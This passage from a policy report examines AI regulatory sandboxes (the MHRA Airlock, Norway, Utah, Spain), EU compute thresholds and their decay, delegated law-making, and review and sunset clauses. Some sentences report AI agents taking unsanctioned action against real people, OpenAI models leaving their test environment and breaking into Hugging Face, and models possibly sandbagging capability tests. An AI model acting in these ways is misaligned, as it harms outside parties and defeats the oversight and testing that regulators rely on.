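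| Utah | n/a | Firms negotiate individually | 12 months, renewable once | A 2025 law on mental health chatbots, based on wider research |

The AI Airlock, which the medicines regulator (MHRA) runs for AI medical devices, has published the most detail. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025) describes how, in the pilot, the company AutoMedica tested a system that looks up official clinical guidelines before it answers a medical question. The system produced no hallucinations in 436 questions, while a baseline model without the lookup produced 23, or about 5%. By the 3/n rule applied earlier to Firstlight, the imaginary X-ray product, this result suggests a true rate below about 0.7%, provided that real users ask similar questions.

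Other pilot projects found problems. Philips used a language model to generate 4,000 artificial radiology reports, and the MHRA worried that using a second model to mark them might repeat the first one's mistakes. The start-up Newton's Tree monitored an AI product at two hospital sites, where reviewers went through 180 reports. At one site, staff were relying on the AI too heavily, partly because of tiredness, time pressure and inexperience. A laboratory test of the software would not have revealed this, because the problem was how people used it.

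None of this measured whether patients did better. In the Airlock's hospital tests, the AI ran alongside doctors on anonymised data, and nobody used its output to treat anyone. That was a sensible precaution for a first trial, but the Airlock has not yet tried a product that acts without a professional's approval, which is what Firstlight would need.

The second phase cost £1 million, according to the MHRA's *AI breakthroughs drive expansion of ‘Airlock’ testing programme* (2025). That is about £143,000 for each of the seven products if the whole cost is divided among them. The MHRA's *Advancing AI Regulation in Healthcare* (2026) records that the government has since promised £1.2 million a year until 2029. These sums are small compared with AISI's budget of at least £60 million a year, and improving a single rule for every hospital could easily justify them.

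However, no regulation is yet known to have changed because of the Airlock. An independent evaluation, summarised in the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026), found that participants liked the scheme and its staff, but their most consistent complaint was that they were still waiting for clearer guidance and policy. The Airlock's technical experts also thought six months was too short and suggested six to twelve.

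The Airlock's findings have at least reached people who can act on them. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026), which had drawn on the Airlock's work, published its recommendations for a new framework on 10 September 2026, more than two years after the Airlock opened. The government said it would respond separately, and the regulations had still to be written. In terms of the delay formula, the sandbox helped with detection, but its evidence then faced the same wait as any other evidence.

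The Information Commissioner's sandbox covers data protection generally, and many of its projects have nothing to do with AI. It gives advice and cannot suspend the law. One early participant, the identity-checking company Onfido, used it to work out how to lawfully study bias in its face-matching software. Jisc, which provides digital services to universities, wrote a code of practice for institutions that analyse student data to find people who need support. The code is useful because universities that never entered the sandbox can follow it.

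Norway's data protection authority runs a similar scheme for AI. In the first round, the national welfare agency wanted to predict which people on sick leave would need longer-term help. The authority concluded that the agency could probably use such predictions under existing law, but doubted whether the law clearly allowed it to train the model on past claimants' records. Although this answer was unwelcome, it was useful to have it before building the system. The government later made the scheme permanent.

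Utah comes closest to an example of a sandbox changing the law. Its AI office made its first agreement with ElizaChat, a mental health chatbot for teenagers, and gave the company 30 days to correct any breach before facing a penalty. The office was also studying mental health chatbots more widely, and in 2025 the legislature required them to tell users that they are not human and restricted the sale of users' health data. The law drew more on the office's research and consultation than on the trial's results, because the trial had barely begun. An office that both studies a technology and supervises trials may therefore be more useful than a sandbox alone.

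The FCA also runs a Supercharged Sandbox for AI, which supplies data and computing power. It received 132 applications and supported 23 firms, according to the FCA's *Theme 4*. In a separate scheme, AI Live Testing, a second group of firms began trials in April 2026, and the FCA plans to publish an evaluation in the first quarter of 2027 (Neopay, *FCA announces second cohort for AI Live Testing*, 2026). If the evaluation compares results for customers in the trial with those for similar people outside it, it will fill a gap left by the older studies.

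### How ready Europe was

The EU AI Act originally gave every member state until 2 August 2026 to have an AI sandbox running. In June 2025 Ahern examined the public plans of all 27 states and sorted them into four groups, from those with a sandbox in operation to those with no detailed plans. Spain was already testing, and Czechia had assigned its sandbox to its national standards agency. The EU later amended the act to move the deadline to August 2027.

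Spain's experience explains why other countries needed longer. It began planning a pilot with the European Commission in 2022 and passed a decree for it in 2023, but the first call for applications opened only in late December 2024. The 12 chosen projects included tools for credit scoring, transcribing emergency calls, facial recognition and screening job applicants. Spain set aside about €4.3 million for the pilot. In December 2025 its AI agency published 16 guides to complying with the act, based on the pilot, so that firms outside it could also benefit.

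Few European governments have much experience running sandboxes. *Choosing Not to Experiment* (2026) counts only 11 for financial technology across 30 EU and European Economic Area jurisdictions. Ahern counts 19 in the EU alone, using a looser definition of what a scheme must do to qualify. The definition matters because an office that only answers questions will have learned little about supervising a live trial.

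The staff shortage is likely to be worse for AI than it was for finance. A financial regulator knows its own industry, whereas a national AI sandbox may receive a medical device one month and recruitment software the next. It needs experts in the models as well as in safety, discrimination and fundamental rights. Other regulators keep their powers during a trial, so the sandbox also has to bring in the data protection authority, the equality body or whoever else is responsible.

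Coordination between countries is harder still. If regulators in two national sandboxes interpret the same duty differently, a developer can apply to the more lenient sandbox and then sell across the single market. Ahern calls this "sandbox arbitrage" and wants the Commission to set common rules. States had to start planning before those rules existed, and the technical standards meant to explain many of the act's duties were also late.

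*Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes* (Buscemi, Simonetto et al., 2025) found the same problem in the testing itself. Developers and officials can choose from a growing number of tests, but these follow no common standard and their results take a lot of work to combine. The paper divides a sandbox project into 29 activities, from the first advice to monitoring after exit, and proposes open-source software that several countries could share. Spain could then check a result from Luxembourg, as testing institutes can check each other's results with Inspect.

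Even a well-run sandbox has to attract firms, and the European version offers them less than its name suggests because it generally relaxes no rules. Following an official technical standard will create a legal presumption that a product complies with the act, but the sandbox's exit report does not. Firms must also show officials their confidential methods and perhaps their mistakes. A large company may prefer to pay lawyers and test independently. Spain's 44 applications for 12 places suggest that there is still demand, at least for a free scheme with a small intake. The compulsory insurance Ahern suggests would protect people harmed in a trial, but a start-up would have to pay the premium.

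### Whether sandboxes suit frontier AI

In each of the successes above, a firm had a product, a known rule blocked the product or confused the firm, and a regulator could limit how many people tried the product. Frontier AI models mostly do not fit this description.

A developer can release a new model in Britain without a waiver, so it has little reason to accept a sandbox's conditions. The firms that need a waiver are those further down the supply chain, such as a hospital supplier that wants a model to do a job reserved for a doctor. The government can use a sandbox to find out whether that particular use is safe, but the underlying model will already be on sale.

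Some of the danger also comes earlier, when companies train models or use them to build their successors. Regulators cannot observe that work through a sandbox for customers, because there is no product yet to trial.

Limiting the number of users works badly when the people at risk are not users. Firstlight could harm only the patients whose scans it read, so a cap of 20,000 reports also limited the damage. A model that helps one user to attack a power company could harm millions of people outside the trial. Isolating the model is only a partial safeguard, because agents in one of AISI's own evaluations took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. If the developer publishes the model's weights, nobody can end the trial after 12 months.

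Trials can also miss rare events. Suppose a model gives seriously dangerous help once in every million requests. A trial of 20,000 requests would have about a 2% chance of revealing this, but a public service handling a billion requests a day would produce 1,000 cases daily. AISI's evaluators try to provoke such cases instead of waiting for them, which is a much more efficient way to look for something rare and malicious.

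Supporters of sandboxes argue, reasonably, that regulators need to learn how frontier models behave in ordinary use, which evaluations teach them little about. The Airlock's record partly supports this. In the Airlock's second phase, the MHRA found that products built on large language models could drift beyond their approved purpose without active guardrails, even if nobody had changed the design. It also found that people tend to check an AI system's output less carefully as they get used to it being right. A rule that relies on a human reviewer may therefore become much less effective at protecting patients within a year.

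Both findings would interest any regulator that deals with general-purpose models. A bank's complaints assistant could start giving financial advice in the same way, and the bank's staff could stop checking its output. But the findings concern reliability and human attention, and the published results from these schemes contain nothing comparable on whether a model can break into networks, help someone make a weapon or escape its operators' control. The Airlock also took on only 12 products in its first two phases, over two years in which the leading models changed several times. The lesson about human reviewers will probably last, but a measured error rate will go out of date unless the regulator repeats the test on each new version.

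The reply therefore justifies using sandboxes to learn about products built on frontier models, provided that regulators share what they find. A sector regulator that discovers a weakness in a widely used model should tell AISI and the other regulators at once, since hundreds of products may share it. Publishing a report a year later is too slow, because an update can introduce a fault overnight. AISI could in turn tell the regulators running sandboxes which failures to look for.

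The idea might also apply to the models themselves, through staged release. Anthropic and OpenAI already give their most powerful cyber models to selected organisations before, or instead of, a public release. Like a sandbox, this limits use to a few people, but it restricts a lawful product until its risks are clearer rather than permitting one the law otherwise forbids. The health commission wants a similar approach for medical AI. The health technology site HTN reports that products would go first to healthcare providers that are ready for them, under extra controls, while the developer gathers evidence for full authorisation.

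For a frontier model, a staged release would give defenders time to repair their systems and let officials see how skilled users use the model. It would not address dangers inside the company, and it could work for an open-weight model only before the weights are published. Its main weakness in Britain is that the developer decides who gets the model and when the trial ends. A government that wanted to set those limits would need the developer's agreement or a legal power to hold back the wider release.

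## Rules that ministers or regulators can update

Some details of a law on frontier AI, such as which models it covers and how developers must test them, will be out of date within a year or two. To avoid passing a new act each time these details need updating, parliament can pass a framework act that sets the aims, the main duties and the limits on everyone's powers, and leaves the details to ministers, a regulator or a standards body.

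Suppose an act required developers of the most capable models to take reasonable steps to prevent serious harm, put a regulator in charge and capped the fines. Ministers could then set the compute threshold in secondary legislation. The regulator could describe adequate testing in a code, and engineers on a standards committee could specify how to protect model weights from theft. If new models made the tests too easy, the regulator would rewrite the code without any change to the act.

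Critics of this design call it "skeleton" legislation, which the Hansard Society describes as bills that contain "powers rather than policy". How far the criticism applies depends on how much Parliament decides. An act that only allowed ministers to regulate AI would leave almost everything to them, whereas the imaginary act above settles who has a duty, what they must prevent and how large the fines can be.

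### Regulations, codes and standards

| | Secondary legislation | Regulator's code | Technical standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author | Ministers and officials | Regulator, often with outside experts | Expert committees, largely from industry |
| Legal force | Binding | Usually a recognised way to comply | Voluntary, unless a law gives it some effect |
| Scrutiny | Parliament accepts or refuses it | Consultation, and sometimes Parliament | Public comment and votes by national standards bodies |
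| Time in a real case | Cat microchipping: nearly five years | Ofcom's first online safety codes: almost 14 months | EU AI Act standards: not adopted after about three years |

Parliament can approve an instrument within weeks, but that is often the shortest part of the process. A power to make rules quickly is of little use if a department takes years to decide what the rules should be. In 2019 the government asked whether owners should have to microchip cats as well as dogs, and 99% of respondents supported the idea. Officials then held two more consultations, and the rule took effect in June 2024, according to HM Treasury, which chose the case to argue for fewer consultations.

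A regulator can draw on its own specialists to write a code, and the code can leave room for better methods. A platform that follows Ofcom's codes counts as complying with the Online Safety Act, but it may use other measures if it can show that they also meet its duties. A frontier AI code could work the same way, so a developer with a better test could use it without waiting for the regulator to adopt it.

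Standards bring in the most engineering knowledge but have been the slowest. In May 2023 the European Commission asked the European standards bodies to write standards for the AI Act by April 2025. Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues (2026), in *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes*, report that the Commission had still not adopted the ones that companies need. Partly for that reason, the EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI, such as systems used in recruitment and credit scoring. The new dates are December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for those built into regulated products, according to Gao (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, complains that the EU only bought itself more time.

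Deckenbrunnen and colleagues nonetheless argue against settling everything early. Companies hesitate to invest when they cannot tell what the law requires, but regulators and engineers learn what a vague duty should mean by trying to apply it, and a premature standard stops that learning. For frontier models, this is a good reason to put test methods in a code rather than a formal standard. A formal standard that named AISI's Zero Energy test, for example, would have been obsolete before it came to a vote.

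### The EU's threshold for general-purpose models

The formal test in Article 51 of the EU AI Act is whether a model has "high impact capabilities". Officials presume that a model above the Act's 10^25 FLOP threshold has them, but its provider can try to rebut this.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. An annex to the act lists the evidence to consider, including the model's size, benchmark results and reach. A model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU is presumed to have a high impact on the market. If someone notices that a small model is unusually good at hacking, designation lets the Commission deal with it.

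The Commission can change the 10^25 figure through a delegated act, a rule that amends or adds to the less essential parts of an EU law. The European Parliament and the member states' governments then have three months to object, which either can extend by another three, but neither can amend the text. The Commission's power lasts five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless either of them opposes the renewal. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) cites this arrangement as an example of the quick revision that regulators need.

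The Commission had not used this power by 27 July 2026, when the latest official consolidated text still set the threshold at 10^25. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported in February that a review of the threshold was among the year's priorities. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had still not committed to a change, although experts and EU governments had urged one. Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months. The threshold negotiators chose in 2023 was still in force on 2 August, when, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026), the Commission's enforcement powers over these models began.

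During the same period the EU passed a full legislative amendment to the act, while its quicker procedure for updating the threshold went unused. The Commission proposed the changes in November 2025 and the European Parliament adopted them in June 2026. Article 51 requires the Commission to update the threshold "when necessary", which lets the Commission judge when that is. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that the act contains no formula for adjusting the threshold automatically.

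### The code of practice

The act sets duties for model providers in general terms, and a code of practice explains how to meet them until standards exist. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, with nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities and campaign groups. They started on 30 September 2024 and published the final text on 10 July 2025, ten weeks after the act's deadline and three weeks before the duties applied.

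The chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all general-purpose models. A third chapter, on safety and security, applies to models with systemic risk. Developers who follow it, among other things, decide in advance what level of risk they will accept and test their models against that level.

About two dozen companies had signed the code by the time the duties began, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the act. No major Chinese developer was on the first list. A company that refuses the code is still bound by the act and has to persuade the Commission that it complies in some other way. Gao's figure of more than 180 signatories is for a separate EU code on labelling AI-generated content.

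The drafters produced detailed rules far faster than the EU's legislators or standards bodies, and most of the leading Western developers accepted them. It is less clear whether companies follow the code under pressure. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post. The Commission's power to enforce the act's duty to report serious incidents did not begin until August.

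### Why a fixed threshold ages

Developers keep finding better algorithms and better training data, so they need less computation to reach a given level of ability. If an ability takes C FLOP today, and that amount falls g-fold each year, then after t years it takes

C / g^t

With g = 3, a developer could match the abilities of a model trained with 10^25 FLOP two years later using 10^25 / 9, or about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP. That is about a ninth of the computation that triggers the EU's presumption of systemic risk.

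The value of g is very uncertain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that put it between 2 and 6. In February 2026, Anson Ho of the research group Epoch AI gave a best guess of about 10 in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, with an 80% chance that the true value was between 2 and 50.

| g | FLOP needed after two years | Time to fall tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (Ho's low end) | 2.5 × 10^24 | 3.3 years |
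| 3 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 2.1 years |
| 10 (Ho's best guess) | 1.0 × 10^23 | 1 year |
| 50 (Ho's high end) | 4.0 × 10^21 | 7 months |

Some estimates are higher still. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looked for models that reached a given score with less training computation than any model before them. By that measure, the computation needed halved about every two months. Ho trusts no single number, because companies rarely publish their training computation and benchmarks seldom last long enough to show a trend, and he admits that his own answer might change from day to day.

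The formula also assumes that algorithmic progress reduces the computation needed by the same factor for every developer, but small developers may benefit less. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), much of the measured progress may come from a few changes that help more as training runs grow. In one of its comparisons, a modern design was 6.3 times as efficient as an older one at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If that pattern continues at larger scales, the formula underestimates how long it will take before someone with modest computing power could build a dangerous model. Distillation, which trains a small model on a large one's output, shortens that time. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of the larger model's ability with about 3% of the training computation.

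The largest training runs have been growing about fivefold a year, according to the safety report. If the largest run used 10^25 FLOP when the EU set its threshold, the largest run three years later would use 1.25 × 10^27. The threshold would then cover many models well behind the frontier. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a recommendation to raise it to 10^26 for roughly this reason.

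*The Closing Window* (2026) draws the opposite conclusion from the same trend in efficiency, arguing that governments must lower a threshold once developers can build a catastrophically dangerous model below it. Both conclusions can be right, because a higher threshold spares developers of ordinary models the paperwork but also lets others reproduce a dangerous ability below it sooner. Suppose a new hacking ability first appears in a model that took 10^27 FLOP to train. At g = 10, other developers could reproduce it with less than 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold, after two years. If the EU had raised its threshold to 10^26, they could do so below the threshold after one year.

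An automatic formula would not settle this, because legislators would have to write a value of g into the law. With Ho's range, a 10^25 threshold could fall to anywhere between 2.5 × 10^24 and 4 × 10^21 after two years, a 625-fold difference. It would be better for officials to re-estimate g at regular intervals and publish their reasoning.

Even an up-to-date threshold would miss the capability that developers can add to a finished model by giving it more computation when it answers. *Beyond Training* (2026) found no existing threshold that counts this computation. OpenAI used less training computation for GPT-5 than for the earlier GPT-4.5, according to an analysis listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. Regulators also have no independent way to check the figures that companies report.

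### South Korea's threshold and other triggers

South Korea's AI Basic Act, a framework act in force since 22 January 2026, requires developers to assess and reduce risks, and to manage safety incidents, for AI systems trained with more than a certain amount of computation. The National Assembly left the threshold to a presidential decree, so the government can change it without a new act. The decree set it at 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold. The government finished the decree about 13 months after the assembly's vote and promised at least a year without fines.

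The United States used the same number in an executive order of October 2023, which required developers to report large training runs. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A president can issue such an order without Congress, and the next president can revoke it the same way. That is a good reason to put the basic duty in an act, even if the number is set elsewhere.

One advantage of a spending threshold is that companies already track their costs. In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill that combined a compute threshold with a spending threshold of $100 million in training costs, but the governor vetoed it. A spending threshold becomes outdated even faster than a compute threshold, because chips get cheaper too. If g is 3 and the price of computation falls by a quarter each year, an ability that cost $100 million costs $6.25 million two years later.

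A threshold based on the developer's size, such as New York's $500 million in annual revenue, does not become outdated in this way and is easy to check. It is a sensible way to identify developers that can afford an audit, but revenue is a poor indicator of how dangerous a developer's models are.

Capability is the most direct trigger for regulatory duties. A model that can break into a hardened network deserves attention no matter how its developer trained it. But nobody knows for certain what a model can do until it exists, so a developer could not tell in advance which duties would apply. Capability tests also go out of date, and a model might deliberately do badly on them.

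The best arrangement is probably two triggers in turn. A fairly low compute threshold would require the developer to notify the regulator and let AISI test the model, and a worrying result would then trigger the expensive duties. Xavier recommends conditional controls of this kind, set out in advance. It makes sense to err on the low side with the compute threshold, because one that is too high could leave a dangerous model untested, while one that is too low would only put some developers through an unnecessary test.

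### Ministers making law in Parliament's place

The more an act leaves open, the more law ministers make themselves. British politicians argued about this in 2025 over the Product Regulation and Metrology Bill, which gave ministers broad powers to set safety rules for goods. Parallel Parliament's *Product Regulation and Metrology Bill [Lords] (First sitting) Debate* (2025) records opponents citing ministers' own past criticism of such powers. Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary responsible for the bill, had warned from opposition in 2018 that delegated powers carry "a risk of abuse by the Executive". The Attorney General had recently criticised Henry VIII powers in a lecture on the rule of law.

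Parliament's record supports the objection. Members rejected 16 instruments between 1950 and June 2022, which would be about one in 2,250 even if they had considered just 500 a year. The count understates their influence somewhat, because a minister who expects opposition may withdraw an instrument before the vote. But members can almost never correct a bad detail in an instrument, and a compute threshold is a detail that might need correcting.

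Parliament also has few people to spot the error. The House of Lords Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee's *13th Report of Session 2026–27* (2026) lists ten members and five staff. They examine every instrument that either House could debate, and that report covers community sentences, rented housing, sanctions on Iran and fees for approving motor vehicles. The committee can draw the Lords' attention to an instrument, but it would need outside help to see that a threshold was ten times too high.

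That help usually comes through consultation. But in September 2026 the Treasury said that ministers no longer always needed to consult the public, and encouraged departments to find other ways of gathering views. Skipping consultation on a technical rule about AI risks removing the only stage at which an outside expert can still get the text changed, though it may be right for less technical rules, such as those on microchipping cats.

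The objection applies most strongly to the planned Regulating for Growth Bill, because ministers could suspend existing laws for a trial and then change them permanently. Carr thinks this sounds like "the mother of all Henry VIII powers" and hopes that it is. A power to change one number in an AI act is much narrower. Parliament would know what it was delegating, whereas a general power over other statutes could be used to change laws that nobody had in mind during the debate.

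The Hansard Society's *Who Controls UK Immigration Law?* discusses AI amendments to the Crime and Policing Bill as an example of rushed law-making and executive overreach. Bills outside technology policy also delegate powers to ministers. UK Parliament's *European Partnership Bill*, for instance, would let ministers implement agreements with the EU by regulations and includes a separate procedure for urgent ones.

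### Limits on the power to update

The minister in charge of the 2025 product safety bill replied that debating every small technical change would waste Parliament's time. By then, according to Parallel Parliament, the government had required affirmative votes in more areas, such as imposing duties on a new kind of business in the supply chain, and had removed most of the bill's Henry VIII powers. Carr argues that the final act is less flexible than it should be, so ministers will need another one sooner.

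British drug law offers a better compromise. Chemists used to get round bans by slightly altering a banned molecule, much as a developer might train a model just below a threshold. Since 2011 the home secretary has been able to ban a new drug temporarily by order. The power covers only drugs that people are misusing, or are likely to misuse, with harmful effects. The home secretary must first consult an expert council or have its recommendation. The ban starts at once but lapses unless both Houses of Parliament approve it within 40 days, and it expires after a year even if they do.

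A minister who wanted to change a compute threshold could work under similar conditions. AISI would give its advice in public, and the minister could depart from it but would have to explain why. Parliament could then judge the new threshold against that advice, which would make an affirmative vote more than a formality.

For less urgent changes, Parliament can require the slower procedure it already uses for some Henry VIII powers. The minister publishes a draft, committees have 60 days to comment, and the minister can revise the text before the vote. At g = 10, the computation needed for a given ability falls by about a third in 60 days, a small enough drop to justify waiting for a chance to correct mistakes.

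A narrow purpose is also easier for courts to enforce. In 2016 the Supreme Court ruled that the Lord Chancellor could not use a Henry VIII power in a legal aid act to deny help to people who failed a residence test, because Parliament had not granted the power for that purpose. A court could likewise strike down rules that ministers made under an AI safety power to favour a domestic company. It would have much less basis for doing so if the act said only that ministers may make rules about AI.

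These limits restrain a minister who does too much. They would not have helped with the EU's threshold, where the Commission did nothing. To address inaction, the act would also need a duty to decide by a set date and give reasons. Even a well-used power can fall behind. In drug law, new substances appeared faster than ministers could list them, so in 2016 Parliament banned the supply of psychoactive substances in general, with exceptions such as alcohol and caffeine. The general duty on AI developers that the Commons committee suggested would similarly cover dangerous models that the current threshold missed.

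## Review and sunset clauses

An official who has the power to update a rule may never use it. Legislators can reduce that risk by putting a deadline in the law. A review clause requires a reassessment by the deadline, while a sunset clause makes a law or power expire then unless someone renews it.

### Four kinds of clause

| Clause | Who acts | On what evidence | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
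| Duty to report | A minister or regulator | Whatever the act lists, often figures on how officials used a power | The law continues |
| Duty to review and respond | A reviewer, then a minister who must reply | The reviewer's findings on whether the law works | The law continues, though a court may order the review |
| Renewal by vote | Parliament, by a motion or an order | Usually the government's own case for renewal | The power lapses, or ministers must end it |
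| Automatic expiry | Parliament, if it wants to pass a new act | None required | The law ends |

A minister can satisfy a duty to report by publishing a document, even if nobody reads it. A duty to respond is harder to ignore because the minister must publicly accept or reject the findings. Neither duty changes the law by itself. Under renewal and expiry clauses, the law lapses unless those who want to keep it act.

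A single law can combine several review and sunset clauses. British law on the armed forces lapses unless both Houses of Parliament approve an order every year. Orders cannot extend it past five years, so Parliament also has to pass a new act at least once in that time.

### Reviews of ordinary regulation

Governments have promised to review their rules far more often than they have reviewed them. In *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010) searched for American federal programmes that practise "planned adaptation", meaning that the government had committed in advance to reconsidering a rule and somebody was systematically gathering new evidence for the review.

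An informal survey of 32 initiatives, mostly in environmental, health and safety regulation, found only five in which an agency had collected new evidence and used it to revise its rules. For more than half, the survey could not confirm that an agency had carried out the initiative or that it had changed anything substantial. Six of these were promises to review rules every two, three or five years. Some other agencies changed rules without collecting new evidence. The road safety agency studied the effects of its past rules, but its staff knew of no case where it had used the studies to revise them. The survey may have missed good examples, but that is unlikely to explain why 27 of the 32 initiatives fell short.

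The most developed of the five programmes concerned air pollution. In 1977 Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency to review its health standards every five years, and these are the reviews that caused problems for the smog law in Marchant's example. The agency often missed the deadline, and it began several reviews only after opponents sued and a court ordered it to. But the reviews changed the standards, tightening some and relaxing others. The agency first targeted visible smoke, then airborne particles smaller than 10 micrometres, and later those smaller than 2.5, as research showed that the smallest were the most harmful.

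A 2015 act requires British ministers to include a review clause in regulations that affect business, or explain why they haven't. Departments must normally finish the review within five years and repeat it every five years, according to *RPC Case Histories PIR Sept 2025* (2025) by the Regulatory Policy Committee, an independent body that checks the government's evidence on regulation.

Departments miss the deadline for most post-implementation reviews. The committee reported in 2021 that they completed only 40% on time, and the figure was still below 40% in early 2025, according to its *Defra improves performance on post implementation reviews but other departments lag behind* (2025). UK Parliament's *What happened next?* reports that, before the act, the National Audit Office sampled regulations from 2005 and found that after four years departments had fully reviewed 29% and had not evaluated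 46% at all. Because the measures differ, we cannot tell from them exactly how much the legal duty helped, but it clearly did not make reviews routine.

One explanation, from the Social Market Foundation think tank, is that a department suffers no consequence for ignoring its duty to review and may prefer not to expose its past mistakes. In Australia, by contrast, departments complete nearly all required reviews on time because the prime minister has made the reviews a priority and the government names departments that are late.

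In April 2025, Britain's Regulatory Policy Committee published a league table naming departments with backlogs of post-implementation reviews. Eight departments then promised to clear theirs, according to the committee's *Post-implementation reviews* (2025). Results a year later were mixed. In May 2026 the business department had five overdue reviews, but only one remained from the previous count. The energy department had missed two of its own deadlines and completed only one review since December, according to the committee's *Progress stalls on post-implementation reviews* (2026).

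Even a punctual review may not lead to a change in the law for years. The 2018 rules on the security of essential services contained a review clause, and the government reviewed them in 2020 and 2022. It proposed the main changes in 2022 but did not introduce the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill until November 2025.

An AI act would also fall outside the general duty, because the 2015 act covers only review clauses in secondary legislation. The official tracker, *Post-implementation reviews outstanding across government 2015 to 2026* (2026), counts only those clauses for the same reason. Parliament would have to write a review clause into the AI act itself.

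### Laws that expire

Colorado passed the first general sunset law in 1976, and within about five years some 36 American states had one. These laws set end dates for government agencies, so that each agency would regularly have to justify its existence. About a dozen states later repealed or suspended their laws. Reviews took up a great deal of legislators' time, and the bodies they abolished were mostly small or inactive boards.

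Texas kept its sunset system and gave it permanent staff. A commission reviews most agencies about every 12 years, and an agency closes unless the legislature passes a bill to keep it. Texas has abolished around 40 agencies outright since 1977. The renewal bills have probably mattered more than the closures, because legislators use them to change how the agencies they keep work.

Britain's Coronavirus Act 2020 combined all of these devices except an independent review. Parliament passed it in six days in March, and most of its temporary powers were to expire after two years. Ministers had to report on the powers every two months, and the Commons had to vote every six months on whether to keep them.

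British MPs voted to keep the temporary powers in the Coronavirus Act 2020 by 330 votes to 24 in September 2020 and by 484 to 76 in March 2021, then renewed them without a formal count that October. They could only accept or reject the temporary provisions as a whole. One of these let police detain people who might be infectious. The Crown Prosecution Service reviewed the charges brought under it in the first year and found every one was wrong, but ministers did not remove the power until December 2021. The votes also gave MPs little control over lockdowns, because ministers had made most lockdown rules under a 1984 public health act.

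The expiry date worked better than the votes. Ministers dropped some powers early, and most of the others ended on schedule in March 2022.

### When a review changes the law

The particle standard shows the value of collecting evidence long before a review. Congress funded a ten-year research programme on questions that would matter in the next reviews. McCray and colleagues argue that scheduling a review encourages research, because scientists and their funders know that somebody will use the results.

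In all five American programmes, the people who assessed the evidence worked separately from those who decided whether to change the rule. Outside scientists check the pollution agency's summary of the research before its policy officials see it. During the pandemic, by contrast, MPs relied largely on reports from the ministers who were using the powers.

Someone must also be forced to make a decision. Lawsuits forced the pollution agency to act, and in Texas the pressure comes from expiry. Such outside pressure seems necessary because agencies rarely volunteer. McCray and colleagues found that planned adaptation had always come from outside the agency concerned. Officials had understandable reasons to be reluctant, including small budgets and the difficulty of enforcing a rule that might soon change.

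British terrorism law provides an example of a sunset clause backed by good data and an independent reviewer. From 2006 police could hold terrorism suspects without charge for up to 28 days, but the limit would return to 14 days unless Parliament renewed the longer limit at least once a year. The Home Office recorded how long police held suspects, and an independent reviewer of terrorism law reported annually. Police held nobody for more than 14 days after July 2007, and in January 2011 ministers let the longer limit lapse. The clause was not the only cause, since a new government had taken office in 2010, but it allowed ministers to restore the 14-day limit by not seeking renewal.

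### Reviews in AI laws

AI laws are too new to have much of a record. The table shows the main reviews due under three of them. The European dates come from the European Commission's *Article 112*, which sets the EU AI Act's review timetable.

| Law | Subject of the review | Due | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Banned practices and high-risk uses | Every year | One report, in May 2026 |
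| | Powers and resources of the AI Office | August 2028 | Not yet due |
| | The whole act | August 2029, then every four years | Not yet due |
| | Enforcement | August 2031 | Not yet due |
| California's SB 53 | Definitions of frontier models and developers | By 1 January 2027, then every year | Not yet due |
| Japan's AI Promotion Act | How the act is working | No fixed date | None known |

The EU's yearly review covers two lists, one of AI practices that the act bans and one of high-risk uses, such as recruitment. Neither deals with frontier models as such, so the review does not cover the compute threshold. The first compulsory evaluation of the whole act comes five years after it entered into force. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubled every eight months, which is AISI's slowest estimate, it would grow about 180-fold in that time.

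The act entered into force on 1 August 2024, so on a natural reading the first yearly review was due by August 2025. The Commission published it on 20 May 2026, as the *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026). The Commission had consulted national governments, received 547 responses from companies, campaigners and others, and sorted 3,791 incidents from an OECD database that draws mostly on news reports. The newest incidents, from May 2025, were almost a year old when the report appeared.

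About 30% of the incidents, or some 1,100, seemed relevant enough to the two lists to warrant closer study. The Commission found one potential gap in the bans, which did not cover systems that create sexual deepfakes of real people or images of child abuse. It proposed no change to the high-risk list but said it would monitor several subjects, including mental health chatbots and political disinformation. One government had suggested banning AI systems intended to develop or distribute malware. The Commission replied that existing EU law seemed to cover that danger, but said it would keep monitoring the issue.

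Most governments thought it was too early to change anything, which was reasonable because national authorities could not yet enforce the bans and the high-risk duties did not yet apply. The yearly deadline meant the Commission had to carry out a review before there was much to assess. It will keep having this problem with the high-risk list, because the reviews continue every year but the high-risk duties now start in December 2027.

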